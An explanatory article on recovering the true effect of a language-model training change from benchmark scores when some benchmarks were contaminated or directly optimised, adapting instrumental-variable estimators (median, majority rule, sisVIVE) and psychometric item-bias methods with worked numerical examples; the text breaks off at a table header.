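# Recovering the true effect of a training change from benchmark scores when some benchmarks were optimised directly

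## The problem and the statistical idea behind it

A benchmark is a shared test for comparing AI systems, made up of a fixed set of tasks and a rule for grading the answers to produce a score. Developers of language models use benchmarks to check whether a change in training has improved a model. The change might be a new mix of data or an added stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers score the model with and without the change and treat the difference as improvement.

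Suppose a developer adds a reinforcement learning stage and compares scores on seven benchmarks before and after (the numbers are invented). Five scores rise by 4 points each, and the other two rise by 11 and 18. The developer had filled the new stage with practice problems modelled on those two tests. The average gain is 7 points. If the model's underlying ability improved by enough to raise each of the seven scores by 4 points, the average overstates the improvement by 75%, and the entire excess comes from the two tests the developer trained for.

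A developer who knows which two scores to distrust can drop them, but often nobody knows which they are. Outsiders rarely see the training data, and a developer's own staff may have only a rough idea of what a very large corpus contains. The problem is to recover the true effect of 4 from the seven gains without knowing which benchmarks were optimised directly.

### How scores rise without ability

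Contamination means that test items, their answers or close derivatives of them reach the model during training. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, warns that a high score may then reflect memory rather than skill. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes three levels of contamination: exact copies, reworded items with the same meaning and, most loosely, items from the same distribution as the test, as when someone trains on a random half of a benchmark.

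Direct optimisation is any training or selection aimed at raising the score on a particular benchmark, whether or not test items entered the training data (contamination). A developer can do it without contamination, for example by writing practice problems in the format of a test, or by training ten versions of a model and releasing the one that scores highest. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a thesis on what benchmark scores measure, lists both contamination and the gaming of popular benchmarks by influential providers among the reasons why scores are an unreliable guide to capability.

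These effects can be large enough to hide a real gain. Singh (2026) measured one of them in *LeakScale*, using 2,048 families of small programming tasks, each with four candidate values. The right choice depended on a private fact that no model could work out from the task. For each model and programming domain, Singh trained two add-on modules, each on the private facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared results on every task between the module that had seen its fact and the one that had not. Without the fact, the models scored about 25%, the rate expected from guessing. With it, accuracy rose by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points, and most of the gain remained when Singh reworded the tasks. Skill could not help on these tasks, so the rise came entirely from exposure to the facts. Because its size varied threefold across models and domains, there is no standard correction to subtract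 from a suspect score.

Singh planted the leaks deliberately, but leaks also occur by accident in ordinary training corpora. *Soft contamination* searched the training corpus of Olmo 3, a language model, for passages that mean the same as a test item without sharing its wording. It found such duplicates for 76% of the test set drawn from CodeForces, a competitive programming site, and for every item of MBPP, a set of Python exercises. In its controlled experiments, training on such duplicates raised benchmark scores by up to 22 points. The usual filters miss these duplicates because they look for matching strings of words.

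Tests that try to detect contamination from a model's behaviour also have limits. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) examined models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Reinforcement learning hid the traces of test items the model had seen earlier in training, and contamination that came late and included worked reasoning left little for a detector to find. As Singh points out, a model can also see an item in training and behave no differently for it, so even a perfect detector would show only that the model had seen the items, not how much its scores were inflated.

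### Instruments and the ratio estimate

Epidemiologists and economists have worked on a similar problem for longer. They use instrumental variables to estimate a causal effect when nobody can run a suitable randomised trial.

Researchers might ask whether a higher body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) raises blood pressure. Body mass index is the exposure, or supposed cause, and blood pressure is the outcome. Heavier people have higher blood pressure on average, but they may also exercise less or eat more salt, and those habits could raise both body mass index and blood pressure. A factor that influences both the exposure and the outcome is called a confounder. Simply comparing heavier and lighter people mixes the effect of weight with the effects of any confounders. Researchers can adjust for the confounders they have measured, but only as well as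 they have measured them, and they cannot directly adjust for the others.

An instrument gets around this. It is some third variable that shifts the exposure and has no other connection with the outcome. Kang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identification and Inference with Invalid Instruments*, a review of the field, set three conditions:

1. The instrument goes along with the exposure (relevance).
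2. It affects the outcome only through the exposure. This is the exclusion restriction.
3. It has no link to the unmeasured confounders (independence).

Mendelian randomisation uses genetic variants as instruments. People's variants are fixed at conception, so later diet, income or illness cannot change them. Some variants strongly affect an exposure, such as alcohol intake. *Reading Mendelian randomisation studies* (Davies, Holmes and Davey Smith, 2018) describes a variant of the gene ALDH2, found in east Asian populations, that makes alcohol unpleasant to drink. In one study, men with two copies of it drank 1.1 grams of alcohol a day on average, and men with none drank 23.7. If carriers also have lower blood pressure, that is evidence that drinking less lowers blood pressure, even if drinkers and abstainers differ in other ways.

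Variants that shift body mass index have much smaller effects, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each copy of variant A raises body mass index by 0.4 units and systolic blood pressure by 0.2 millimetres of mercury. If the variant affects blood pressure only through weight, then 0.4 units of body mass index must have produced the 0.2 millimetres, and one unit would produce 0.5. This figure is called the ratio estimate, and it is the instrument's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the exposure. No confounder appears in the calculation because it compares people by variant rather than by habits.

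A second variant, B, raises body mass index by only 0.2 units. It should raise blood pressure by 0.1 millimetres, which again gives a ratio of 0.5. If the effect is linear and the same for everyone, valid instruments of different strengths give the same estimate, apart from sampling error.

### A gene with a second function

Researchers can easily check the first condition by testing whether carriers differ in body mass index. The exclusion restriction is harder to check because it requires that the gene have no other route to the outcome, and biologists seldom know everything a gene does. Many genes do several things, which geneticists call pleiotropy. In *The effect of genetically predicted higher adulthood body mass index*, a plan for a systematic review of this question, Gatua, Chen and colleagues (2026) expect violations of the exclusion restriction to be the main source of bias in the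 studies they will collect. They expect the same problem in drug trials. When researchers use a weight-loss drug to study weight's effect on blood pressure, the drug may also act on blood pressure directly.

Suppose variant C raises body mass index by 0.3 units, and the added weight raises blood pressure by the expected 0.15 millimetres of mercury. The variant also changes how the kidneys handle salt, which raises blood pressure by another 0.30 millimetres.

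| Variant | Effect on body mass index | Effect on blood pressure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| C (second function) | 0.3 | 0.45 | 1.5 |

Variant C triples the apparent effect of weight, and the average of the three ratios comes out at 0.83 where the truth is 0.5. Nothing about C taken alone would give it away; a ratio of 1.5 is a perfectly possible answer. Windmeijer, Farbmacher and colleagues (2017), in *On the Use of the Lasso for Instrumental Variables Estimation*, write the general relation in one line. In the notation of the review, it reads

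Γ_j / γ_j = β + π_j / γ_j

Here γ_j is the effect of instrument j on the exposure, Γ_j is its effect on the outcome, β is the causal effect of interest, and π_j is the part of the instrument's effect on the outcome that bypasses the exposure. A valid instrument has π_j equal to zero, so its ratio Γ_j/γ_j equals β. An invalid instrument's ratio is off by π_j/γ_j, so the same π_j causes a larger error when the instrument has a weaker effect on the exposure. If C had shifted body mass index by 0.1 units instead of 0.3, with the same effect on the kidneys, its ratio would have been 3.5.

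Second functions have misled real studies. Davies and colleagues give the example of HDL ("good") cholesterol. The standard estimate pools many genetic variants, assuming that none affects the outcome by a second route, and makes HDL look protective against coronary heart disease. But variants that raise HDL also tend to affect LDL cholesterol and triglycerides, two other blood fats. Estimators that allow for such side effects give results closer to zero, and Davies and colleagues conclude that HDL is unlikely to play a major causal role in the disease.

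### Methods for an unknown few bad instruments

The older textbook position was that a researcher needs at least one instrument known to be valid. This requirement is hard to meet when the instruments are genetic variants. Researchers often have dozens of candidates (Windmeijer and colleagues used 96 for body mass index) and good reason to think that some are invalid, but no reliable way to tell which.

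Statisticians and econometricians have worked out what one can do in that position. Donald Andrews stated a version of the key condition in 1999, in work on selecting valid instruments. In 2008 Chirok Han proposed taking the median of the ratios, which converges to the true effect as the sample grows if more than half of the instruments are valid. That assumption is now called the majority rule. *Instrumental Variables Estimation With Some Invalid Instruments* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2014; journal version 2016) proved that the data determine a single answer under the same assumption, and supplied a fast estimator that screens for invalid instruments while estimating the effect. *Confidence Intervals for Causal Effects with Invalid Instruments using Two-Stage Hard Thresholding* (Guo, Kang and colleagues, 2016; published 2018) used a voting procedure in which each instrument helps assess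 the validity of the others. It relaxed the assumption to the plurality rule, under which the valid instruments need only form the largest group giving the same value.

The 2014 paper applied the method to real data, estimating the effect of obesity on health-related quality of life in 3,712 Wisconsin high school graduates. The researchers first used three genetic variants, then added a fourth, from the gene BDNF, which other work had linked to cognitive function as well as weight. The estimator excluded the fourth variant, although nothing in its input marked that variant as suspect. This is encouraging, but the estimates with and without the variant differed by only about 0.001, with a standard error of 0.022, so the example cannot show that excluding it brought the estimate closer to the truth.

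In their later review, Kang and colleagues ran a range of methods on ten genetic variants for body mass index in 292,757 participants of the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Most of the methods found that extra weight raises systolic blood pressure, but estimates of the size of the effect clustered near two values, 0.40 and 0.68 millimetres of mercury per unit of body mass index. The three methods that identify which variants they reject all rejected the same one. The method that rejected only that variant gave an estimate in the lower cluster, while the two that also rejected one or two others gave estimates in the upper cluster. The confidence intervals overlapped, so the methods do not strictly contradict each other, but a user who wanted a precise number would have had to choose between the two clusters.

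Each of the seven benchmarks similarly gives its own estimate of how much the training change improved the model. Most of these estimates may be sound, but an unknown few include an effect that did not come through ability, just as part of variant C's effect on blood pressure did not come through weight. The question is whether estimators developed for genetics can separate the real effect of a training change from the inflated scores, and under what conditions they would fail.

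As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied the majority or plurality rule to benchmark scores, so anyone who wants to do this has to derive the application from scratch. The closest work is Singh's experiment, which treats contamination as a cause and measures its effect by controlling which models are exposed to which data, without using instruments. *IV Co-Scientist* (2026) uses language-model agents to propose and criticise candidate instruments for causal questions in other fields.

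The analogy with genetics calls for caution in two respects. First, developers target benchmarks deliberately, whereas genes acquire second functions for reasons unrelated to any study, and a single purchase of training data could inflate four of the seven scores at once. Second, the "underlying ability" that all seven benchmarks supposedly share has no independent measurement, whereas body mass index can be measured with a scale and a tape.

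## What the true effect is, and what part a benchmark plays

To recover the true effect of a training change, a developer first needs a definition of it that does not depend on any one benchmark. Education researchers have a workable definition. Halpin and Gilbert (2024), in *Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects are Unduly Dependent on the Specific Outcome*, consider trials in which some pupils receive a new teaching programme and all pupils then sit a test. They divide the programme's effect on the test into a part that comes through a change in the skill being tested and a part specific to the questions used. By definition, the first part would also appear on a test of the same skill with different questions.

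The same definition works for language models, with capability, meaning underlying ability, in place of the pupils' skill. The true effect, τ, is the change in capability that the training change causes. It is the part of the gain that should reappear on a new benchmark of the same capability, written after training ended.

### One training change, many outcomes

In the genetic studies, many instruments shift one exposure, which shifts one outcome. A training change is instead a single intervention that shifts capability, which then shifts the scores on many benchmarks. The training change is the closest thing here to an instrument, with capability as the exposure. The benchmark scores are outcomes, so a benchmark is not an instrument in the textbook sense.

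The equations nevertheless have the same form. Suppose that the score on benchmark j, on a suitable scale, rises by λ_j for each unit of capability. This number is the benchmark's loading. A training change that raises capability by τ then raises the score by λ_j τ, plus whatever it adds by other routes, such as leaked answers. That addition is the inflation, b_j. The observed change in the score is

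d_j = λ_j τ + b_j

The earlier equation for instrumental variables, multiplied through by γ_j, is

Γ_j = γ_j β + π_j

| Instrumental variables | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Γ_j, effect of instrument j on the outcome | d_j, observed change on benchmark j |
| γ_j, effect of instrument j on the exposure | λ_j, loading of benchmark j |
| β, effect of the exposure on the outcome | τ, true effect of the training change |
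| π_j, effect that bypasses the exposure | b_j, inflation |
| Γ_j/γ_j, ratio estimate | r_j = d_j/λ_j, implied effect |
| Valid instrument (π_j = 0) | Clean benchmark (b_j = 0) |

Geneticists measure the first link, from variant to exposure, and want to find the second, whereas a developer has to supply the second link, from capability to score, and wants to find the first. The algebra is the same in both cases because each equation multiplies the two links together. A clean benchmark's implied effect equals τ, and any other benchmark's implied effect is off by b_j/λ_j.

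Kang and colleagues point out that p instruments give p equations in p + 1 unknowns, which are β and one π_j for each instrument. A developer with seven benchmarks likewise has seven equations and eight unknowns. In the earlier example, the gains were 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 11 and 18 points, and every loading was 1. A true effect of 4 fits these gains if the training change inflated the last two scores by 7 and 14 points. A true effect of 11 fits them equally well if the change somehow lowered the first five scores by 7 points each and inflated the last by 7. Rerunning the same benchmarks cannot rule out the second explanation.

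The developer therefore has to assume something about the b_j. The majority and plurality rules are assumptions about how many of the b_j are zero. The proofs that these rules give a unique answer use only the equations, so they hold for benchmarks as well as for genes, provided the developer knows the loadings and none is zero.

The exclusion restriction also has a counterpart, which requires the training change to affect a score only through capability. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor*, showed what this kind of restriction implies for tests and questionnaires. If a randomised treatment affects several measures only through one underlying trait, its effect on each measure, divided by that measure's loading, must be the same for all of them. For benchmarks, this means that all the r_j must be equal.

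VanderWeele and Vansteelandt stress that a trait can account for the correlations among measures even if a treatment also affects those measures in other ways. Benchmark scores may rise and fall together across hundreds of models, and a particular training change may still act on three of the benchmarks directly. The two tested their own example, a psychological questionnaire called the Satisfaction with Life Scale, and found strong evidence that its items do not relate to later mortality as a single underlying "life satisfaction" would require.

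### Where the loadings come from

Geneticists can estimate γ_j because they observe the exposure, but nobody can observe a model's capability, so the loadings λ_j cannot be estimated the same way. They have to come from other models tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, because the developer's two training runs give only one change per benchmark, and that change mixes λ_j, τ and b_j.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a statistical model that provides them. The researchers, from the research group Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula is

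score = sigmoid(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. It is steep if they are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

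The equation for d_j needs a straight line, and log-odds provide one. The odds are the share of correct answers divided by the share of wrong ones, so a score of 60% has odds of 1.5, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. Taking log-odds of both sides of the formula gives

log-odds of score = slope × (capability − difficulty)

Subtracting the value without the training change from the value with it removes the difficulty:

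change in log-odds = slope × change in capability

This is d_j = λ_j τ, the equation for a clean benchmark, with the slope as the loading.

Suppose a training change lifts a score from 60% to 70%. The log-odds rise from 0.41 to 0.85, a change of 0.44. With an illustrative slope of 1.5, the implied effect is 0.44/1.5, or 0.29 capability units. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models have gained about 0.55 units a year, so 0.29 would be roughly half a year's progress at the frontier. A rise from 85% to 95% is also ten points, but the log-odds rise by 1.21, which implies an effect of 0.81 units at the same slope. Comparing gains in percentage points, as in the example of the seven benchmarks, is safe only when the benchmarks have similar slopes and starting scores.

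Random guessing scores about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and the formula doesn't account for that floor. If the developer first rescales the scores so that 25% counts as zero, the rise from 60% to 70% becomes 0.54 in log-odds instead of 0.44.

It is also uncertain whether log-odds are the right scale. Ho and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted about equally well. Under that model, percentage points are linear in capability between the cutoffs. If two benchmarks have equal slopes, a gain from 50% to 60% on one then implies the same improvement in capability as a gain from 85% to 95% on the other. In log-odds, the second gain is about three times the first. Because the estimators rely on agreement among benchmarks, a developer should check that the answer holds on both scales, or choose benchmarks on which both runs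 score in the middle range, where log-odds are nearly linear in percentage points.

The unit and zero point of the capability scale are arbitrary. Doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does adding the same number to every capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving one benchmark, the common-sense test WinoGrande, a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. This choice doesn't affect whether benchmarks agree on the effect of a training change, because an added constant cancels when the developer subtracts one run's capability from the other's, and a change of units multiplies every implied effect by the same factor.

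The choice of what counts as one benchmark matters more. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight in their fit. A rule that counts benchmarks would also count it twice. Their model also treats capability as a single number, which they acknowledge is a simplification, since a real gain in coding may exceed the gain in mathematics.

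### Loadings from contaminated models

The models used to estimate the loadings may themselves have trained on test items. If this inflates all their scores by the same amount in log-odds, it does no harm, because it only makes the benchmark look easier than it is, and difficulty cancels out of the comparison.

The loading is biased when inflation is correlated with capability. For example, stronger models may have been trained on more web text, and so on more of the test. Suppose a benchmark's true slope is 1.5 and, among the reference models, inflation rises by 0.5 in log-odds with each unit of capability. If the models' capabilities were known, the fitted slope would be 2.0. A clean gain of 0.44 would then imply an effect of 0.22 instead of 0.29, which is lower than the estimates from benchmarks with unbiased loadings.

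Now suppose the training change brings the usual amount of contamination. Capability rises by 0.29 units, which adds 0.44 to the log-odds, and leaked items add another 0.15, for a total of 0.59. Dividing by the fitted slope of 2.0 gives 0.29, which is the true gain in capability. With loadings like these, a benchmark appears uncontaminated when the training change contaminated it about as much as is normal for such a gain.

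The bias can also make a clean gain look too large. This happens when the weaker models are the more contaminated ones, perhaps because small developers tuned them for a popular leaderboard, which makes the fitted slope too low. A bias in the same proportion on every benchmark would only change the units, but one that differs between benchmarks scatters the estimates from clean benchmarks and may make some of them agree with inflated ones. In practice the fit also has to estimate the reference models' capabilities from the same scores, so widespread contamination distorts those estimates too.

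Ho and colleagues exclude models heavily optimised for a particular benchmark, such as the many agent set-ups built for SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test. This removes the most obvious cases. Their test for benchmark gaming found no statistically significant sign of it in the data. A developer could also estimate the loadings from in-house models of several sizes, all trained on one carefully filtered corpus.

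New benchmarks have had the least time to leak, but few models do well on them yet, so most scores lie on the flat part of the curve. Ho and colleagues warn that their difficulty estimates for such benchmarks are uncertain and probably too high, and the slope estimates must suffer from the same shortage of data.

### Two training runs or two released models

A developer can train a model with and without the change under study, keeping the code, data and computing budget otherwise the same. This comparison works like a randomised trial. The training change causes any difference in scores beyond chance variation, such as that from the order of the training data, which repeated runs average out. There is no confounding to remove, so the developer only has to measure how much of each difference came through capability. This requires no instrumental variable, and the developer borrows only the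 methods for handling invalid ones.

An outsider who compares two released models has to estimate the difference in capability and also work out what caused it. The newer model may be larger and trained on better data, as well as having an added reinforcement learning stage, so even an exact estimate of the difference would leave its cause unknown.

Agreement among benchmarks does not show that the training change caused the improvement. The equality that VanderWeele and Vansteelandt derived holds for any variable related to the measures only through the underlying trait, even if the variable's relation to the trait is confounded. If the newer model is better because it is larger, all the clean benchmarks will still give consistent estimates of the improvement, and a careless reader may attribute all of it to reinforcement learning.

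Many of the results that Ho and colleagues gathered from outside sources used different scaffolds for different models. A scaffold is the software that surrounds a model during a test. A better scaffold raises a score without any change in training, and that rise would count as inflation in the equation for d_j.

### Training changes as instruments

Instrumental variables could also be used in a way closer to the textbook method. A developer who has tried twenty training changes could treat each change as an instrument, the score on one benchmark as the exposure, and real-world performance as the outcome, measured, for example, by the share of customers' requests that the model resolves.

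Suppose one training change raises the benchmark score by 4 points and the resolved share by 2, a ratio of 0.5 resolved-share points per benchmark point. Another change, aimed directly at the benchmark, raises the score by 16 points and the resolved share by the same 2, a ratio of 0.125. Across many training changes, these ratios show how much real-world improvement to expect from each point on the benchmark. They describe how useful the benchmark is as a guide, whereas τ concerns a single training change.

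This approach needs a trustworthy measure of real-world performance for every training change, and a developer who had one would rely less on benchmarks. It also treats the score as a cause. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt distinguish between an underlying trait affecting a later outcome and the measures of that trait affecting it. A benchmark score does not itself resolve anyone's request, so the ratio is better understood as a conversion rate between two effects of capability, the score and real-world performance.

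### Test questions that favour one group

Psychometricians, who measure mental traits, have worked for decades on a problem closer to the developer's than anything in genetics. A test question, or item, shows differential item functioning when people of equal ability in two groups have different chances of answering it correctly. For example, an arithmetic question about cricket scores may favour children who know the rules of cricket. The groups may also differ in arithmetic ability, and psychometricians call this difference "impact". The gap between the groups' scores on each item combines impact with any differential item functioning.

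The groups in this research are usually defined by something like sex or language. Halpin and Gilbert instead compare the two arms of a trial, which matches the benchmark case almost exactly. In the linear version of their model, a treatment changes the average score on an item by the item's slope times the effect on the skill, plus an effect specific to that item. Item-specific effects can arise when a test uses questions from programme materials that only the treated pupils saw, which is a form of contamination. Halpin and Gilbert cite two reviews of school programmes, in mathematics and in science, where the average effects were 0.30 and 0.27 standard deviations larger on tests the researchers had developed themselves than on independent tests.

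A school trial has the large advantage of hundreds of pupils in each arm, so researchers can estimate the slopes from the trial itself. A developer has only one model, or a handful, in each arm. Equal ability can also be harder to define for models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), which compares versions of a benchmark in different languages, notes that a classical analysis would require equating the groups on ability. That is ill-defined in its setting, because a test's language affects how well models perform.

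Traditional methods compare the other items with anchor items, which the analyst assumes are fair. A bad anchor can ruin the analysis. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, give an example with five items of equal slope, of which three are fair and two favour one group by 0.6 and 0.8 in log-odds. If these were five benchmarks with loadings of 1 and the true effect were 0.3, the implied effects would be 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.1. An analyst who used the fifth benchmark as the anchor would conclude that the true effect was 1.1. This account, in which the training change also lowered the first three scores by 0.8 and the fourth by 0.2, fits the scores exactly as well as the correct one.

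*DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows how to proceed when no item is known to be fair. In the notation used for benchmarks, adding a constant c to τ and subtracting λ_j c from every b_j leaves the predicted answers unchanged, so each value of c gives a different account that fits the data equally well. To choose among these accounts, Chen and colleagues assume that the absolute values of the item effects add up to less in the true account than in any other, which they call the minimal L1 condition. They use this condition instead of looking for the account with the most fair items because estimated item effects are almost never exactly zero, and a full search would have to consider every combination of items.

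Their procedure first treats an arbitrary item as fair and fits the model. It then shifts the result by whatever constant makes the sum of absolute item effects smallest. The starting item need not really be fair, because the shift corrects for a bad choice. For benchmarks with known loadings, the whole procedure reduces to choosing the τ that minimises

Σ |d_j − λ_j τ|

For the five benchmarks above, this sum is 1.4 at a true effect of 0.3, 2.0 at 0.9 and 2.6 at 1.1. The procedure correctly picks 0.3.

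Chen and colleagues proved that their condition holds whenever all the slopes are equal and more than half of the items are fair. Unequal slopes can raise the share of fair items required. If ρ is the largest slope divided by the smallest, a share above ρ/(1 + ρ) guarantees the condition. When ρ is 2, that threshold is two-thirds.

The difference matters even with five benchmarks. Suppose the two inflated ones have loadings of 2 instead of 1 and their implied effects are still 0.9 and 1.1, so the observed changes are 1.8 and 2.2. The sum is now 2.8 at the true effect of 0.3 but only 2.2 at 0.9. The procedure gives 0.9, three times the true effect, although three of the five benchmarks are clean and the plain median of the implied effects is still 0.3. This happens because the procedure in effect takes a median of the implied effects weighted by loading, and the two inflated benchmarks have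 four of the seven units of weight.

The two-thirds figure guarantees success, but the procedure can succeed with fewer fair items if some of the others err upwards and some downwards. A developer should not count on that, because contamination usually pushes scores up.

Halpin (2024), in *Differential test functioning via robust scaling*, proposed an estimator that gives no weight to items whose implied effects lie far from the rest. As the number of people taking the test grows, it converges on the most common implied effect, so it is correct whenever fewer than half of the items imply a wrong effect. Halpin and Gilbert tested it in simulations of a 16-item test with 500 people in each group and a true effect of 0.4, varying the share of items on which the treatment had no effect. When that share was below half, the estimator was much less biased than the plain average. At exactly half,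 its estimates split into two clusters, and above half, they settled on zero.

Evidence on whether such corrections work for real tests is mixed. Halpin and Gilbert reanalysed 34 datasets from 22 trials of educational programmes and found that allowing for item-specific effects substantially reduced how much results depended on who had developed the test. *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes* (Gilbert and Soland, 2026) examined 54 effect sizes from 32 studies. Accounting for how much effects varied between items reduced the gap between researcher-developed and independent tests only from 0.14 to 0.12 standard deviations. The two analyses used different methods and different collections of studies, so both findings may be right. A gap might remain if every item on a test favoured the programme equally, because a method that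 relies on differences between items could not detect this.

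## The majority rule and the median estimator

The developer has seven equations and eight unknowns, and so needs another assumption. The majority rule is the assumption that more than half of the inflations b_j are zero.

The example below is invented, in arbitrary units, and has unequal loadings.

| Benchmark | Loading λ_j | Observed change d_j | Implied effect r_j |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
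| 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 8.8 | 8 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 10 |

The true effect is 2. The first five benchmarks are clean, and the training change inflated the sixth by 6.6 and the seventh by 7.2. A developer who averages the seven implied effects gets 4, twice the true effect.

### Why a clean majority settles the answer

Suppose one analyst believes the true effect is τ, another believes it is τ′, and each lists more than half of the seven benchmarks as clean. Each list has at least four benchmarks, so the two lists must share at least one, j. Both analysts agree that the inflation of j is zero, so d_j = λ_j τ and d_j = λ_j τ′. Since λ_j is not zero, τ and τ′ must be equal.

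Kang and colleagues give this short proof in their review, and it works for any number of benchmarks. The value of τ determines every inflation, because b_j = d_j − λ_j τ. In the example, a true effect of 8 would leave only benchmark 6 clean, far short of a majority.

In their original paper, Kang and colleagues proved a more general result that also covers cases without a majority. Suppose a researcher assumes only that at least m of the instruments are valid. The researcher lists every set of m instruments whose ratio estimates all agree, and records each set's shared estimate. The data determine the causal effect if and only if every set on the list has the same shared estimate. Kang and colleagues call this the consistency criterion.

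They illustrate it with four instruments whose effects on the exposure are γ = (1, 2, 3, 4), assuming that at least two are valid. If their effects on the outcome are Γ = (1, 2, 3, 8), the ratios Γ/γ are 1, 1, 1 and 2. The only pairs that agree are those among the first three instruments, and they all give 1, so the answer is unique. If instead Γ = (1, 2, 6, 8), the ratios are 1, 1, 2 and 2. The first two instruments agree on 1 and the last two agree on 2, so nothing in the data favours either value.

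The answer depends on m as well as on the data. If the researcher could assume only that at least one instrument was valid, even the first set of numbers would be ambiguous, because the fourth instrument might be the valid one, which would make the effect 2. When m is more than half of the instruments, the overlap argument guarantees a single answer whatever the numbers are.

A reviewer of the paper raised an awkward case in which the last 8 in (1, 2, 6, 8) is replaced by a very slightly larger number. The third and fourth ratios then no longer agree exactly, only the first pair remains on the list, and the criterion gives an effect of 1. But no finite amount of data could distinguish this case from the ambiguous one. Benchmark scores always contain some noise, so even clean benchmarks will never agree exactly, and a developer needs an estimator that tolerates approximate agreement.

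### The median of the implied effects

Han's estimator is the median of the ratios. For benchmarks, the developer sorts the implied effects and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if there is an even number of them. In the example, the sorted values are 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 8 and 10, so the median is the fourth value, 2. If more than half of the values equal τ, the median must equal τ, whatever the others are.

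*Consistent Estimation in Mendelian Randomization with Some Invalid Instruments* (Bowden, Davey Smith and colleagues, 2016) compares estimators by their breakdown level, the share of instruments that can be invalid before an estimator becomes biased even with unlimited data. This level is 0% for the usual weighted average of the ratios, since a single invalid instrument is enough to bias it, and 50% for the median. In the example, if the implied effect of benchmark 7 were 1,000 instead of 10, the mean would rise from 4 to about 145 and the median would still be 2.

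The median also stays close to the true effect when most benchmarks are only nearly clean. A large training corpus may contain traces of many tests, so few benchmarks may have an inflation of exactly zero, in which case the majority rule, strictly speaking, fails. But if more than half of the implied effects lie within some distance δ of the true effect, the median does too.

Han's guarantee holds as the sample grows. The sample is people in genetics, but for benchmarks it is test questions and repeated training runs, while the set of benchmarks stays fixed. More questions make each implied effect more precise, so the clean ones move closer together.

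Kang and colleagues' review describes a partial check on the majority rule. If the rule holds and the invalid instruments give ratios far from the true effect, one cluster should contain more than half of the ratios. A developer who finds no such cluster has evidence against the rule. Finding one is weaker evidence for it, because the cluster could consist of benchmarks that the training change inflated similarly.

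The median can be extended to more than one kind of capability. *Selecting Valid Instrumental Variables in Linear Models with Multiple Exposure Variables* (Liang, Sanderson and Windmeijer, 2022) considers outcomes that depend on several exposures. Here, that would be a training change with separate effects on, say, coding and reasoning, tested on benchmarks that draw on both in different proportions. Each estimate then needs a pair of benchmarks, which gives two equations for the two effects.

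With 21 instruments there are 210 pairs, and the plain median over all of them requires at least 16 valid instruments, because 15 would form only 105 pairs, exactly half. For each instrument, Liang and colleagues instead take the median over the pairs that include it, then take the median of those 21 results. This requires only 12 valid instruments, one more than the simple majority needed with a single exposure. To use this method on benchmarks, the developer would also have to know two loadings for each benchmark.

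### A penalised estimator

Kang and colleagues took a different route in their original paper. They started from two-stage least squares, the standard method in instrumental-variable studies. Its first stage predicts the exposure from the instruments, and its second regresses the outcome on that prediction. The usual version assumes that every instrument is valid. Their estimator, sisVIVE ("some invalid, some valid instrumental variables estimator"), instead gives each instrument its own direct effect on the outcome and makes these effects costly. It chooses the causal effect β and the direct effects π_j to minimise

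½ ‖P_Z(Y − Dβ − Zπ)‖² + κ Σ |π_j|

Here Y is the outcome, D the exposure and Z the table of instruments, each with one entry or row per person. P_Z keeps only the part of a variable that the instruments can predict. The first term measures how badly the model fits that part. The second is the penalty, whose size κ the analyst sets. (Kang and colleagues write λ for κ.)

Limiting the number of non-zero direct effects π_j would require the same exhaustive search that Chen and colleagues avoided for test items. Penalising the sum of the absolute values of the π_j, as in Lasso regression, is much faster and still sets many of them to exactly zero. The method treats instruments with π_j = 0 as valid. It does not penalise the causal effect β, because β may be large.

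The calculation has two steps:

1. Remove from the outcome and the instruments whatever runs parallel to the predicted exposure, and estimate the π_j from what remains with an ordinary Lasso.
2. Subtract the estimated direct effects from the outcome, and regress the result on the predicted exposure to obtain β.

When κ is very large, every π_j is zero and the method reduces to ordinary two-stage least squares. When κ is zero, there is no unique solution because the model again has one unknown too many. Kang and colleagues choose κ by cross-validation, which fits the model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. They found that identifying every invalid instrument matters much more than keeping every valid one. Discarding a valid instrument only reduces precision, whereas keeping an invalid one causes bias.

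They tested sisVIVE on simulated data with 2,000 people and ten instruments, repeating each setting 1,000 times. Each invalid instrument had a direct effect of 1 on the outcome, and the number of invalid instruments ranged from zero to nine. They compared sisVIVE with a naive version of two-stage least squares, which treated all ten instruments as valid, and an "oracle" version, which was given the list of valid ones. With fewer than five invalid instruments, sisVIVE came close to the oracle and did much better than the naive version. With five or more, it did about as badly as the naive version.

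Supplementary simulations with 500 repetitions varied the relative strength of the instruments (the size of their effects on the exposure). The table gives sisVIVE's median absolute error when the instruments were strong overall and correlated with one another.

| Invalid instruments, out of ten | All equally strong | Invalid ones twice as strong | Valid ones twice as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
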